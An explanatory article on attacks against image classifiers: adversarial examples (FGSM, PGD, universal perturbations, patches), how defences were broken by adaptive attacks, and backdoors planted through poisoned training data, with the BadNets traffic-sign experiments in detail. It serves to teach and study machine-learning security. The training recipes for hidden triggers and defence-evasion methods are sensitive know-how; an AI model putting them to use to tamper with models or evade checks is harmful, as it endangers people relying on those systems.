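# Adversarial examples and backdoor attacks on image classifiers, and the explanation attacks that followed

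## How an image classifier works and how it can be attacked

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign". In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tampered with the training of a classifier of American traffic signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On signs without a sticker, the classifier was almost as accurate as one trained normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the tampering.

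The hidden rule in that classifier is a backdoor, also known as a trojan. Researchers had known since 2013 of a different weakness in neural networks, the adversarial example, in which the attacker makes a small change to the picture and leaves the classifier untouched. Defences against backdoors followed quickly. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey that analyses 183 papers on the subject, dates the first defences to 2018. Some defences rely on images that show which parts of a picture counted most towards the label, and attackers have since found ways to falsify those images.

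### What a classifier computes

Inside the computer a picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The classifier is a function, written $F_\Theta$, that turns this list into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The symbol $\Theta$ stands for the function's adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, of which a large network has millions. The calculation runs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds its biases and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$:

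$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the picture, and $a_i$ holds the outputs of layer $i$, called its activations. The units that produce them are called neurons. The final layer outputs a class score for each class, and a formula called softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The 95% in the stop-sign case was one of these probabilities. It measures how strongly the network favoured one class over the others, but a network that outputs 95% is not necessarily right 95% of the time.

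Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply filters at every position in a picture. A filter is a small grid of weights, 5 by 5 for example, and it produces a map of where some local pattern occurs. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. Training can also produce filters or neurons that respond to something a human would consider irrelevant, such as a small yellow square, if doing so lowers the error on the training images.

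The weights come from training on images with known labels. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label $z_i$ of each training image $x_i$, and training looks for the weights with the smallest total loss:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Training uses the gradient, a list of numbers giving how much the loss would rise or fall after a tiny change in each weight. The training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Finding the true minimum is generally infeasible, so training ends at one of very many good settings of the weights. Two training runs without tampering normally end with different weights, even on the same images, which makes it hard to check a suspicious network against a reference copy.

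To judge the result, the owner measures its accuracy on a validation set, a collection of labelled images that played no part in training.

When Gu and colleagues wrote, training a large network from scratch could take weeks on many processors. A common way to avoid this is transfer learning, in which the user takes a network that somebody else trained for one task, keeps most of its layers and retrains the last few on images for a new task. This can take a few hours on a single graphics processor, because filters for edges and shapes are useful for both tasks.

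### Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, separates attacks on a deployed model from attacks during training.

Once a model is in use, an attacker without access to its internals can still change its inputs. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, after training, so that an untampered model misclassifies it. If $f(x)$ is the label that the model gives to image $x$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. An attacker who knows the weights can use the gradient again, this time holding the weights fixed and computing how the loss changes with each pixel. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion.

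Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or alters training examples to change what the model learns. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples affected, so 500 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 is a rate of 1%. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images have false labels, such as a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, every image keeps a correct label, and the attacker can manipulate only the pictures. An attacker who controls the model can alter its weights directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

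Not all poisoning produces a backdoor. Some of it aims to wreck the model's accuracy across the board, and some aims to change the prediction for a few particular images. A backdoor gives the attacker a rule that works on images nobody has yet taken. Let $f_c$ be the classifier that honest training would have produced, $f_b$ the backdoored one, $T(x)$ the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $y_t$ the target class, the label that the attacker wants. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

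$$f_b(x) = f_c(x) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ without the trigger}$$

$$f_b(T(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for every image } x$$

Real backdoors meet both conditions only approximately. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several types of the function $T$, including pasting a sticker onto the picture, blending a faint pattern into all of it and bending it slightly. The second condition also varies. Some backdoors respond only to images from one class, so that a sticker works on stop signs but not on warning signs. Gu and colleagues use a wider definition, under which the wrong label may depend on the image, or any wrong label may count as success.

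The terminology is not settled. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), a paper on backdoors in face recognition, Chen, Liu and colleagues call the trigger a key. NIST calls it a backdoor pattern and also allows "trojan", although most authors use "trojan" for the whole backdoor.

Both adversarial examples and backdoor attacks can use stickers, which makes the two easy to confuse. With an adversarial sticker, the network has not been tampered with, and the attacker has to compute a pattern that makes it misclassify the image. With a backdoor, the attacker first chooses a sticker, perhaps an inconspicuous one, and the network is then trained to associate it with the wrong label. This freedom to choose the sticker requires a second point of access. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control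 of both training and test data, since someone has to train the association into the network and someone has to put the sticker in front of the camera later.

Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated. They regard adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas backdoors rely on what neural networks are meant to do, which is to recognise some property of an input and treat such inputs specially. This is a strong argument, because a network that learns "yellow square means speed limit" from its training images has learned correctly, and the fault is in the images somebody gave it.

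### Measuring a backdoor

Each of the two conditions has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images, not already of the target class, that receive the target label. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, write them as probabilities over test images $x$ with true labels $y$:

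$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\left[f(x) = y\right]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right]$$

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images divided equally among ten classes. The attack success rate excludes the 1,000 images that belong to the target class. The tester adds the trigger to the other 9,000, and if 8,910 of them receive the target label, the attack success rate is 99%.

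Leaving out the target class matters because its images should receive the target label anyway. Including them would give a network with no backdoor a "success rate" of about 10%. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues lacks this exclusion, so comparing figures between papers requires knowing which version each one uses.

Even with the exclusion, the attack success rate does not start at zero, because networks without a backdoor also misclassify some images as the target class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured this baseline by training on entirely clean labels and counting how many triggered images were still classified as the target. The rate was 0.1% with trucks as the source and deer as the target, and 6.1% with dogs as the source and cats as the target. A defence that reduces the success rate to 6% for dogs has therefore removed about all of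 the backdoor's measurable effect, while the same rate for trucks would mean that part of the backdoor still works.

Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much alone. A broken network that outputs the target class for every image has an attack success rate of 100%, but a clean accuracy of only 10% on the test set above. Some papers report an error rate instead of a success rate. Gu and colleagues, for example, measure the error on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error indicates a successful attack.

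A clean validation set measures only the first number. A backdoored network that meets the first condition gives the same answer as a network without a backdoor to every image in the set, so its accuracy is the same regardless of what it does when a trigger appears. Collecting more clean images only makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise. By contrast, Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance figures usually expose poisoning that ruins a model's overall performance.

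The user could test for triggers, but would have to guess what they look like. Even if the user knows that the trigger in a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, each fully black or fully white, there are 512 possible patches and 676 places to put them. That makes 346,112 candidates, each of which must be tested on several images. Allowing for colour, larger patches and faint patterns that cover the whole picture makes an exhaustive search infeasible. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, summarise work by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that, for some constructions, no efficient test of inputs and outputs can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

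### What the attacker and the defender hold

A defender's options beyond checking accuracy depend on the threat model, a description of what the attacker and defender each know, have and can change. Three threat models cover most of the work on image classifiers.

In the first, the attacker is a malicious trainer. The user lacks the computing power to train a network, so they fix the architecture (the number and size of the layers and the function $\phi$) and pay somebody else to find the weights. The trainer may add or relabel images, change the settings of the training program or write weights in by hand. Because the architecture is fixed, the trainer cannot add a second network that looks for the sticker and overrides the first. The trainer also does not see the user's validation set. Gu and colleagues assume that the user accepts the weights if accuracy on that set reaches some threshold,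 which might come from a service contract or from a simpler network that the user trained in-house. To defend against the attack, the user has the finished weights, a clean validation set and often the original training images, since customers of commercial services upload their own, but does not know what happened during training.

A contributor of training data has far less power. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set, and who can add only a few images, or a few dozen. An insider on a company's data-collection team could do this. The defender runs the training and has the full training set, the architecture and the finished network, but doesn't know which handful of images are bad. If the defender draws the validation set from the same collection, some of the bad images may end up there too. If they are mislabeled, they won't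 reveal the backdoor, because a backdoored network gives them the attacker's label and the test counts that answer as correct.

The third attacker publishes a pre-trained model in an online repository for people to download. Like the malicious trainer, the publisher controls all of the original training. However, the publisher does not know what the user will do with the model, and the backdoor has to survive whatever retraining the user carries out. The new task may not include the old target class, so Gu and colleagues use a looser definition of success, requiring only that a triggered image receive a different label from the one that a model without the backdoor would give it after the same retraining. The defender has the downloaded weights and clean images for the new task. The repository usually names a public training set and validation set for the original task, but the user has only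 the publisher's word that the model was trained on nothing else.

In NIST's terms, the contributor has training data control, while the trainer and the publisher have model control. The type of control an attacker has determines which defences the victim can use. Abad and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training, and only the victim of a malicious contributor can use the first two kinds. Victims of a malicious trainer or publisher receive a finished network and have to inspect or repair it. Most of the literature assumes that these defenders have some clean images set aside. Xu and colleagues instead consider a defender who has no labelled images and whose suspicious model is already in service.

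### Saliency maps

A defender who has the network's weights can also examine which parts of a picture led to a label. A saliency map is an image that estimates how much each part of the input influenced a prediction. The simplest kind uses the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a classifier whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. For very small changes to a given picture, a deep network behaves roughly like such a sum, with the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels as the weights. Plotting the size of the gradient at each pixel gives the map, which takes a single backward pass through the network. These maps are detailed, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, object that they look nearly the same for every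 class. Grad-CAM instead uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter has produced a coarse map of the places where its pattern occurs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the weighted maps together, and keeps only the positive values, which mark evidence for the class. For VGG, a widely used network, the result is a heat map of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the original picture. On the stop sign with the Post-it note, a defender would hope to find the hottest cells on the note, although an attacker who expects this check can try to make the map misleading.

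## Adversarial examples against an untampered classifier

Until 2013, researchers commonly assumed that a change too small to see would not alter the label a well-trained network gives a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the assumption by searching for such changes directly. Given an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, they chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

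$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\|r\|_2$, the $\ell_2$ norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, adjusting the weighting until they found a small change that still flipped the label. The search worked on every image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled several different altered pictures "ostrich", although each looked the same as its original. They named these altered pictures adversarial examples.

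Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

The examples also transferred between networks. Those computed for a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a separately trained network with layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused no errors. Some also worked on networks trained on a different half of the data. An attacker who cannot obtain a classifier's weights can therefore train a substitute and compute examples against it, which may also fool the original.

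### Computing the change

Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the reverse, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a weighted sum. Take a class score $w^\top x$ and allow each pixel value to move by at most $\epsilon$. The score rises most if every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

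$$w^\top\left(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\right) = w^\top x + \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 8/255 per value, about 3% of the range, the score shifts by $8/255 \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.96$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and with weights all of that size the typical shift is about 0.017. Whether 0.96 is enough to flip the label depends on how far apart the class scores are, but for a given mean weight the shift grows with the number of pixels while the change to each one stays the same.

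For a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x), y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient and one step. In its best-known demonstration, changes of about the smallest size that an 8-bit image can record made GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, classify a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with a much larger change per pixel ($\epsilon = 0.25$), one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

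The linear account explains why a single cheap step works at all, but it holds only close to the original picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that as the permitted change grows, the damaging changes line up less and less with the gradient at the starting point. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

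$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, and the step size $\alpha$ is 2. A pixel value of 100 may rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108, but if the next step takes it to 110, the projection brings it back to 108. A limit on the largest change to any single value is an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

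PGD usually begins at a random point within the limit. To test whether some starting points lead to a much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They extrapolated from their experiments to conjecture, without proof, that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients. PGD has become the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

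### Patterns that work on any picture

All of these attacks compute a new change for each image, but some adversarial patterns, like backdoor triggers, work on images that the attacker has never seen. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern $v$ that changes the label of most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ fails on an image, the algorithm adds to $v$ the smallest change that pushes that image over the boundary to another label, then projects $v$ back within the size limit.

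"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes single patterns that change a network's labels for most pictures they are added to. Each pattern was computed from 10,000 pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and could change a pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. On 50,000 other pictures, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels, depending on the network. A pattern made for the network VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels in each of five other networks. Most pictures ended up in a handful of classes, although the method did not aim for any particular wrong label, so even an untampered network can have something like a target class.

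An adversarial patch is closer still to the sticker on the stop sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on making the change small and instead replaced part of the picture outright. Let $A(p, x, l, t)$ be the image $x$ with patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$. They searched for the patch that makes a chosen label $\hat{y}$ most probable on average:

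$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t)\right)\right]$$

The patch cannot depend on any one scene because the average is taken over many pictures, positions and angles. Brown and colleagues printed a patch and laid it on a table beside a banana. The network VGG16 classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence without the patch, and as a toaster with 99% confidence when the patch was there. In digital tests, the patches worked far better than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size. Brown and colleagues attribute this to classifiers learning to give one label per picture, which rewards them for picking out the most conspicuous object.

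The printed patch was less reliable on a phone app it was not designed for, where it had to fill a significant part of the picture. Still, a good patch approximately meets the second condition for a backdoor, $f(T(x)) = y_t$, on a network that nobody has tampered with. Finding a pattern that reliably produces one label therefore does not prove tampering.

### Flaws in the network or features of the data

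Gu and colleagues, in distinguishing backdoors from adversarial examples, treated the latter as bugs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, contend that many of them arise because the network has learned something true about its training data. They define a feature as any function $g(x)$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object is. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change $\delta$:

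$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot g(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot g(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A feature can be predictive but fragile. Ordinary training does not select against such a feature, because it lowers the loss as well as any other, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people do not notice.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network took it for another class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures look ordinary but have the wrong labels. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when each class had a fixed replacement, so that all dogs, for example, carried the same wrong label. Guessing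 would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. The result with fixed replacements is stronger evidence, because a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to give the wrong answer. It also answers an objection in Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), which showed that faint traces of robust features explain part of the accuracy with random labels.

In the main reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that carry no such information. He trained ten further networks for the same task, and at each step of the attack he pushed the image towards the wrong label for the network under attack and towards the right label for the other ten. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on its intended network but transferred to a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with a transfer rate of 52.1% for ordinary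 PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network classified just 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one particular network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this and said they had never meant to exclude bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs would leave the fragile features in place.

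In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many adversarial examples rely on fragile features and how many are bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and checked whether the altered image also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, the attack had probably altered a feature of the data. When the limit on the size of the alteration was very small, a sizable share of successful attacks were bugs. Beyond a certain limit, most relied on fragile features. Random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes returned about 86% of the bugs, which had not transferred to the copies, to their correct label, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label. Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

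These results weaken the contrast that Gu and colleagues drew. A network that uses a faint but predictive pattern has learned its data correctly, just as a backdoored network has. With a backdoor, however, the pattern is predictive only because an attacker made it so.

### Defences and the attacks that broke them

Many early defences made it harder for attackers to find adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities output by a first, seemed to stop the attacks of its day. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) designed stronger attacks and found that the defence had limited value.

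Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference that supposedly withstood an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them seemed strong because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless. Adversarial examples still existed, but standard attacks could not find them, so Athalye and colleagues wrote adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

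Suppose a defence passes each picture through a cleaning step $h$ before the classifier $f$, and $h$ has no usable gradient but barely alters the picture, so $h(x) \approx x$. The attacker still runs the picture through $h$, but computes the gradient as if $h$ did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps. Against defences that transform the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, much as Brown and colleagues did for their patch. Against defences that run a long internal loop, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

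Used on their own, six of the seven defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh kept 55% on handwritten digits. Several warning signs could have exposed the problem earlier: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, or an attack still fails when the permitted change is unlimited. A working attack with no limit must defeat any classifier, since the attacker can replace the whole picture.

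The two remaining defences both used adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, trains on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats:

$$\min_\Theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x+\delta), y\right)\right]$$

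Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. For larger limits on the perturbation, though, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way have no resistance to PGD, because they adapt to the narrow set of examples that one step produces. Training against PGD worked better but required large networks. Small ones assigned every picture to one class. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, their best network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly after the attack, was 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% using their own attacks, so the original claim held up.

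Researchers usually compare the robustness of models on RobustBench, a public ranking based on a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Test images and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean change in clean accuracy against ordinary networks |
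|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 has 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. That is a large improvement on 2017, but an attacker can still flip about one in five of the pictures the model would otherwise classify correctly. The 75.28% figure covers only changes within the limit, so it is little guide to how the model handles patches, which are not bound by it. Athalye and colleagues also note that training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

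### Comparison with backdoors

| | Adversarial example for one image | Universal perturbation or patch | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | After training | Before deployment, and again when showing the trigger |
| What the attacker alters | One input | Any input | The training data or the weights, then any input |
| Who chooses the pattern | An optimisation program, for that image | An optimisation program; the attacker can partly disguise the result | Usually the attacker |
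| Does it work on other images? | Not by design | On most of them | On nearly all of them, or on all from one class |
| Does it work on other models? | Often | Often, but less reliably | Only on the tampered model and models derived from it |

The last row matters for repair because training a new network from scratch on trustworthy images removes the backdoor, but the new network will have its own adversarial examples, and some computed for the old one will probably still work. Attackers can also combine the methods, for instance by adding adversarial perturbations to poisoned images that keep their correct labels. They can also use the same gradient search to change a saliency map instead of the predicted label.

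Some defences use adversarial examples to find backdoors. In convolutional networks, Niu and colleagues found that PGD attacks on clean images disproportionately often change the label to the backdoor's target class, which helps a defender guess that class. Other researchers ran PGD on triggered images and found that it often restores the original label, but takes more steps than it needs to change the label of a clean image. A defender can therefore detect triggered inputs by counting the steps.

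Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, examined whether these links hold in a newer kind of network. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between tokens over a series of layers. An extra token gathers what the network needs for the final label. Knowing the trigger, Karayalçin and colleagues averaged the difference that it makes to the activations $a^l$ in layer $l$ over $N$ pairs of images:

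$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(a^l(T(x)) - a^l(x)\right)$$

To test whether this "trigger direction" drives the backdoor, researchers edited the weights so that the layers could no longer produce output along it. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. A real defender would not know the trigger, so this edit is a research tool rather than a repair method.

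They then ran PGD with a limit of 8/255 on models trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. When the attacks started from clean images, their link to the target class was weak. With a sticker-like trigger, or one that slightly bends the picture, around 5% of attacks ended in the target class at the higher poisoning rates, and other classes attracted similar shares. With a pattern blended into the whole picture, only 0.2% did, compared with the roughly 1% expected if attacks were spread evenly over the classes. A defender who took the most common class to be the target would often be wrong. Results on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset were closer to those of Niu and colleagues.

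The type of trigger also mattered inside the network. A visible sticker changes its pixels by far more than 8/255, so PGD cannot reproduce it. For two subtler triggers, the bending and a slight reduction in colour depth, the attacks that reached the target class did push the activations along the trigger direction in the middle layers.

The link was stronger when PGD started from triggered images. Roughly 20% to 50% of the attacked images returned to their original class. In the later layers, PGD pushed the activations strongly against the trigger direction for every type of trigger, often even when the image ended up in a third class. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that PGD needs extra steps on triggered images because it first has to undo the trigger's effect. They also cite work by Min and colleagues that found the opposite effect, in which adversarial examples reactivated backdoors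 in models that a defence had apparently cleaned.

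## The BadNets attack by a malicious trainer

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues acted as the malicious trainer. They tested the attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, then on one of American traffic signs, and finally on a network that the victim retrains for Swedish signs.

### Fitting a trigger detector into a fixed network

The user fixes the architecture, so the trainer cannot add a branch that detects the trigger and overrides the label. The trainer must produce the same behaviour through the weights alone.

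Gu and colleagues left the search for those weights to ordinary training. They picked a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on a copy of each, gave the copies the labels they wanted and added them to the training set. If $P$ is the set of images they picked, training now minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right) + \sum_{i \in P} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(T(x_i)), y_t\right)$$

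The first sum is the user's task and the second is the attacker's. Because the training set keeps the original of each stamped image with its correct label, it contains pairs of images that differ only in the trigger but have different labels. The network has to use the trigger to classify both correctly. In some cases the training error did not settle until Gu and colleagues changed the step size or the number of images processed at a time.

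### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Trained without a backdoor, it reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in all the clean images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

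In a single-target attack, the trigger makes the network classify one chosen digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5. There are 90 such pairs, and Gu and colleagues tried them all with the single-pixel trigger. The highest error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, was 0.09%, for 1s meant to be classified as 5s. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 images of the digit 1, so the attack failed on one of them. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and for some pairs it was slightly below. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.17 points is 17 extra mistakes, which a user could not notice without an honestly trained copy for comparison.

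The all-to-all attack makes the network label each triggered digit as the next one up, so a triggered 3 is labelled 4. This is more demanding than raising the score of one class, because the network still has to recognise the digit before giving it a different label. It did so with an average error of 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with 0.50% on clean images for the honestly trained network.

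Gu and colleagues then looked at the 16 filters in the first layer. In both the single-pixel and the pattern all-to-all networks, some filters appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger. The researchers took this as a hint that deeper layers would represent the trigger in only a few neurons.

BadNets also varied the share of triggered images in the training set between 10% and 50%. A larger share lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones. The attack still worked at 10%, the lowest share tested. For MNIST that means several thousand images, far more than an outsider could easily slip into someone else's training set. Chen and colleagues later needed only a few dozen to backdoor a face recognition model.

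### Traffic signs

For traffic signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects in a photograph. Its convolutional layers extract features from the whole picture, a second part proposes boxes that may contain a sign, and a third part labels the contents of each box. The training data came from a set of 8,612 images of American signs, with a box and a label for each sign. The network had to distinguish only three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

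The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them in digitally, using the bounding boxes to find each sign and scale the sticker to it. They could not match the sticker to the sign's angle, which the data did not record. In the single-target attack, the network classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

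| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

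The attack succeeded on more than 90% of stop signs with each sticker, but it was less well hidden than on digits. Average clean accuracy fell by less than a point with the yellow square and rose slightly with the flower, but it fell by 2.9 points with the bomb. Accuracy fell more on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, where it was 3.6 to 12 points lower than in the honest network. A user who knew what accuracy to expect for each class might have grown suspicious of the bomb network without seeing a triggered image.

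In the random-target attack, a sticker may produce any wrong label. Gu and colleagues trained these networks by giving each stamped sign a randomly chosen incorrect label. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on stamped signs was 1.3%. Guessing among three classes would give about 33%, so the network had evidently learned to recognise the sign and avoid its correct label. Clean accuracy was 86.4%, 3.6 points below the honest network, which Gu and colleagues call a marginal difference.

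The honest network served as a control. It correctly classified 82.0% of signs with the yellow square, including 81.3% of the stop signs. Some of the errors therefore come from the sticker covering part of the sign, but they are far too few to explain a 90% success rate.

Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it to test whether a backdoor trained on images with stickers pasted in would respond to a paper one. It did, but this was one picture of one sign, and they give no success rate over different distances, angles or lighting. A car's camera would capture many images of the sign as the car approached the junction, and a single picture cannot show whether the classifier would keep mislabelling the sign.

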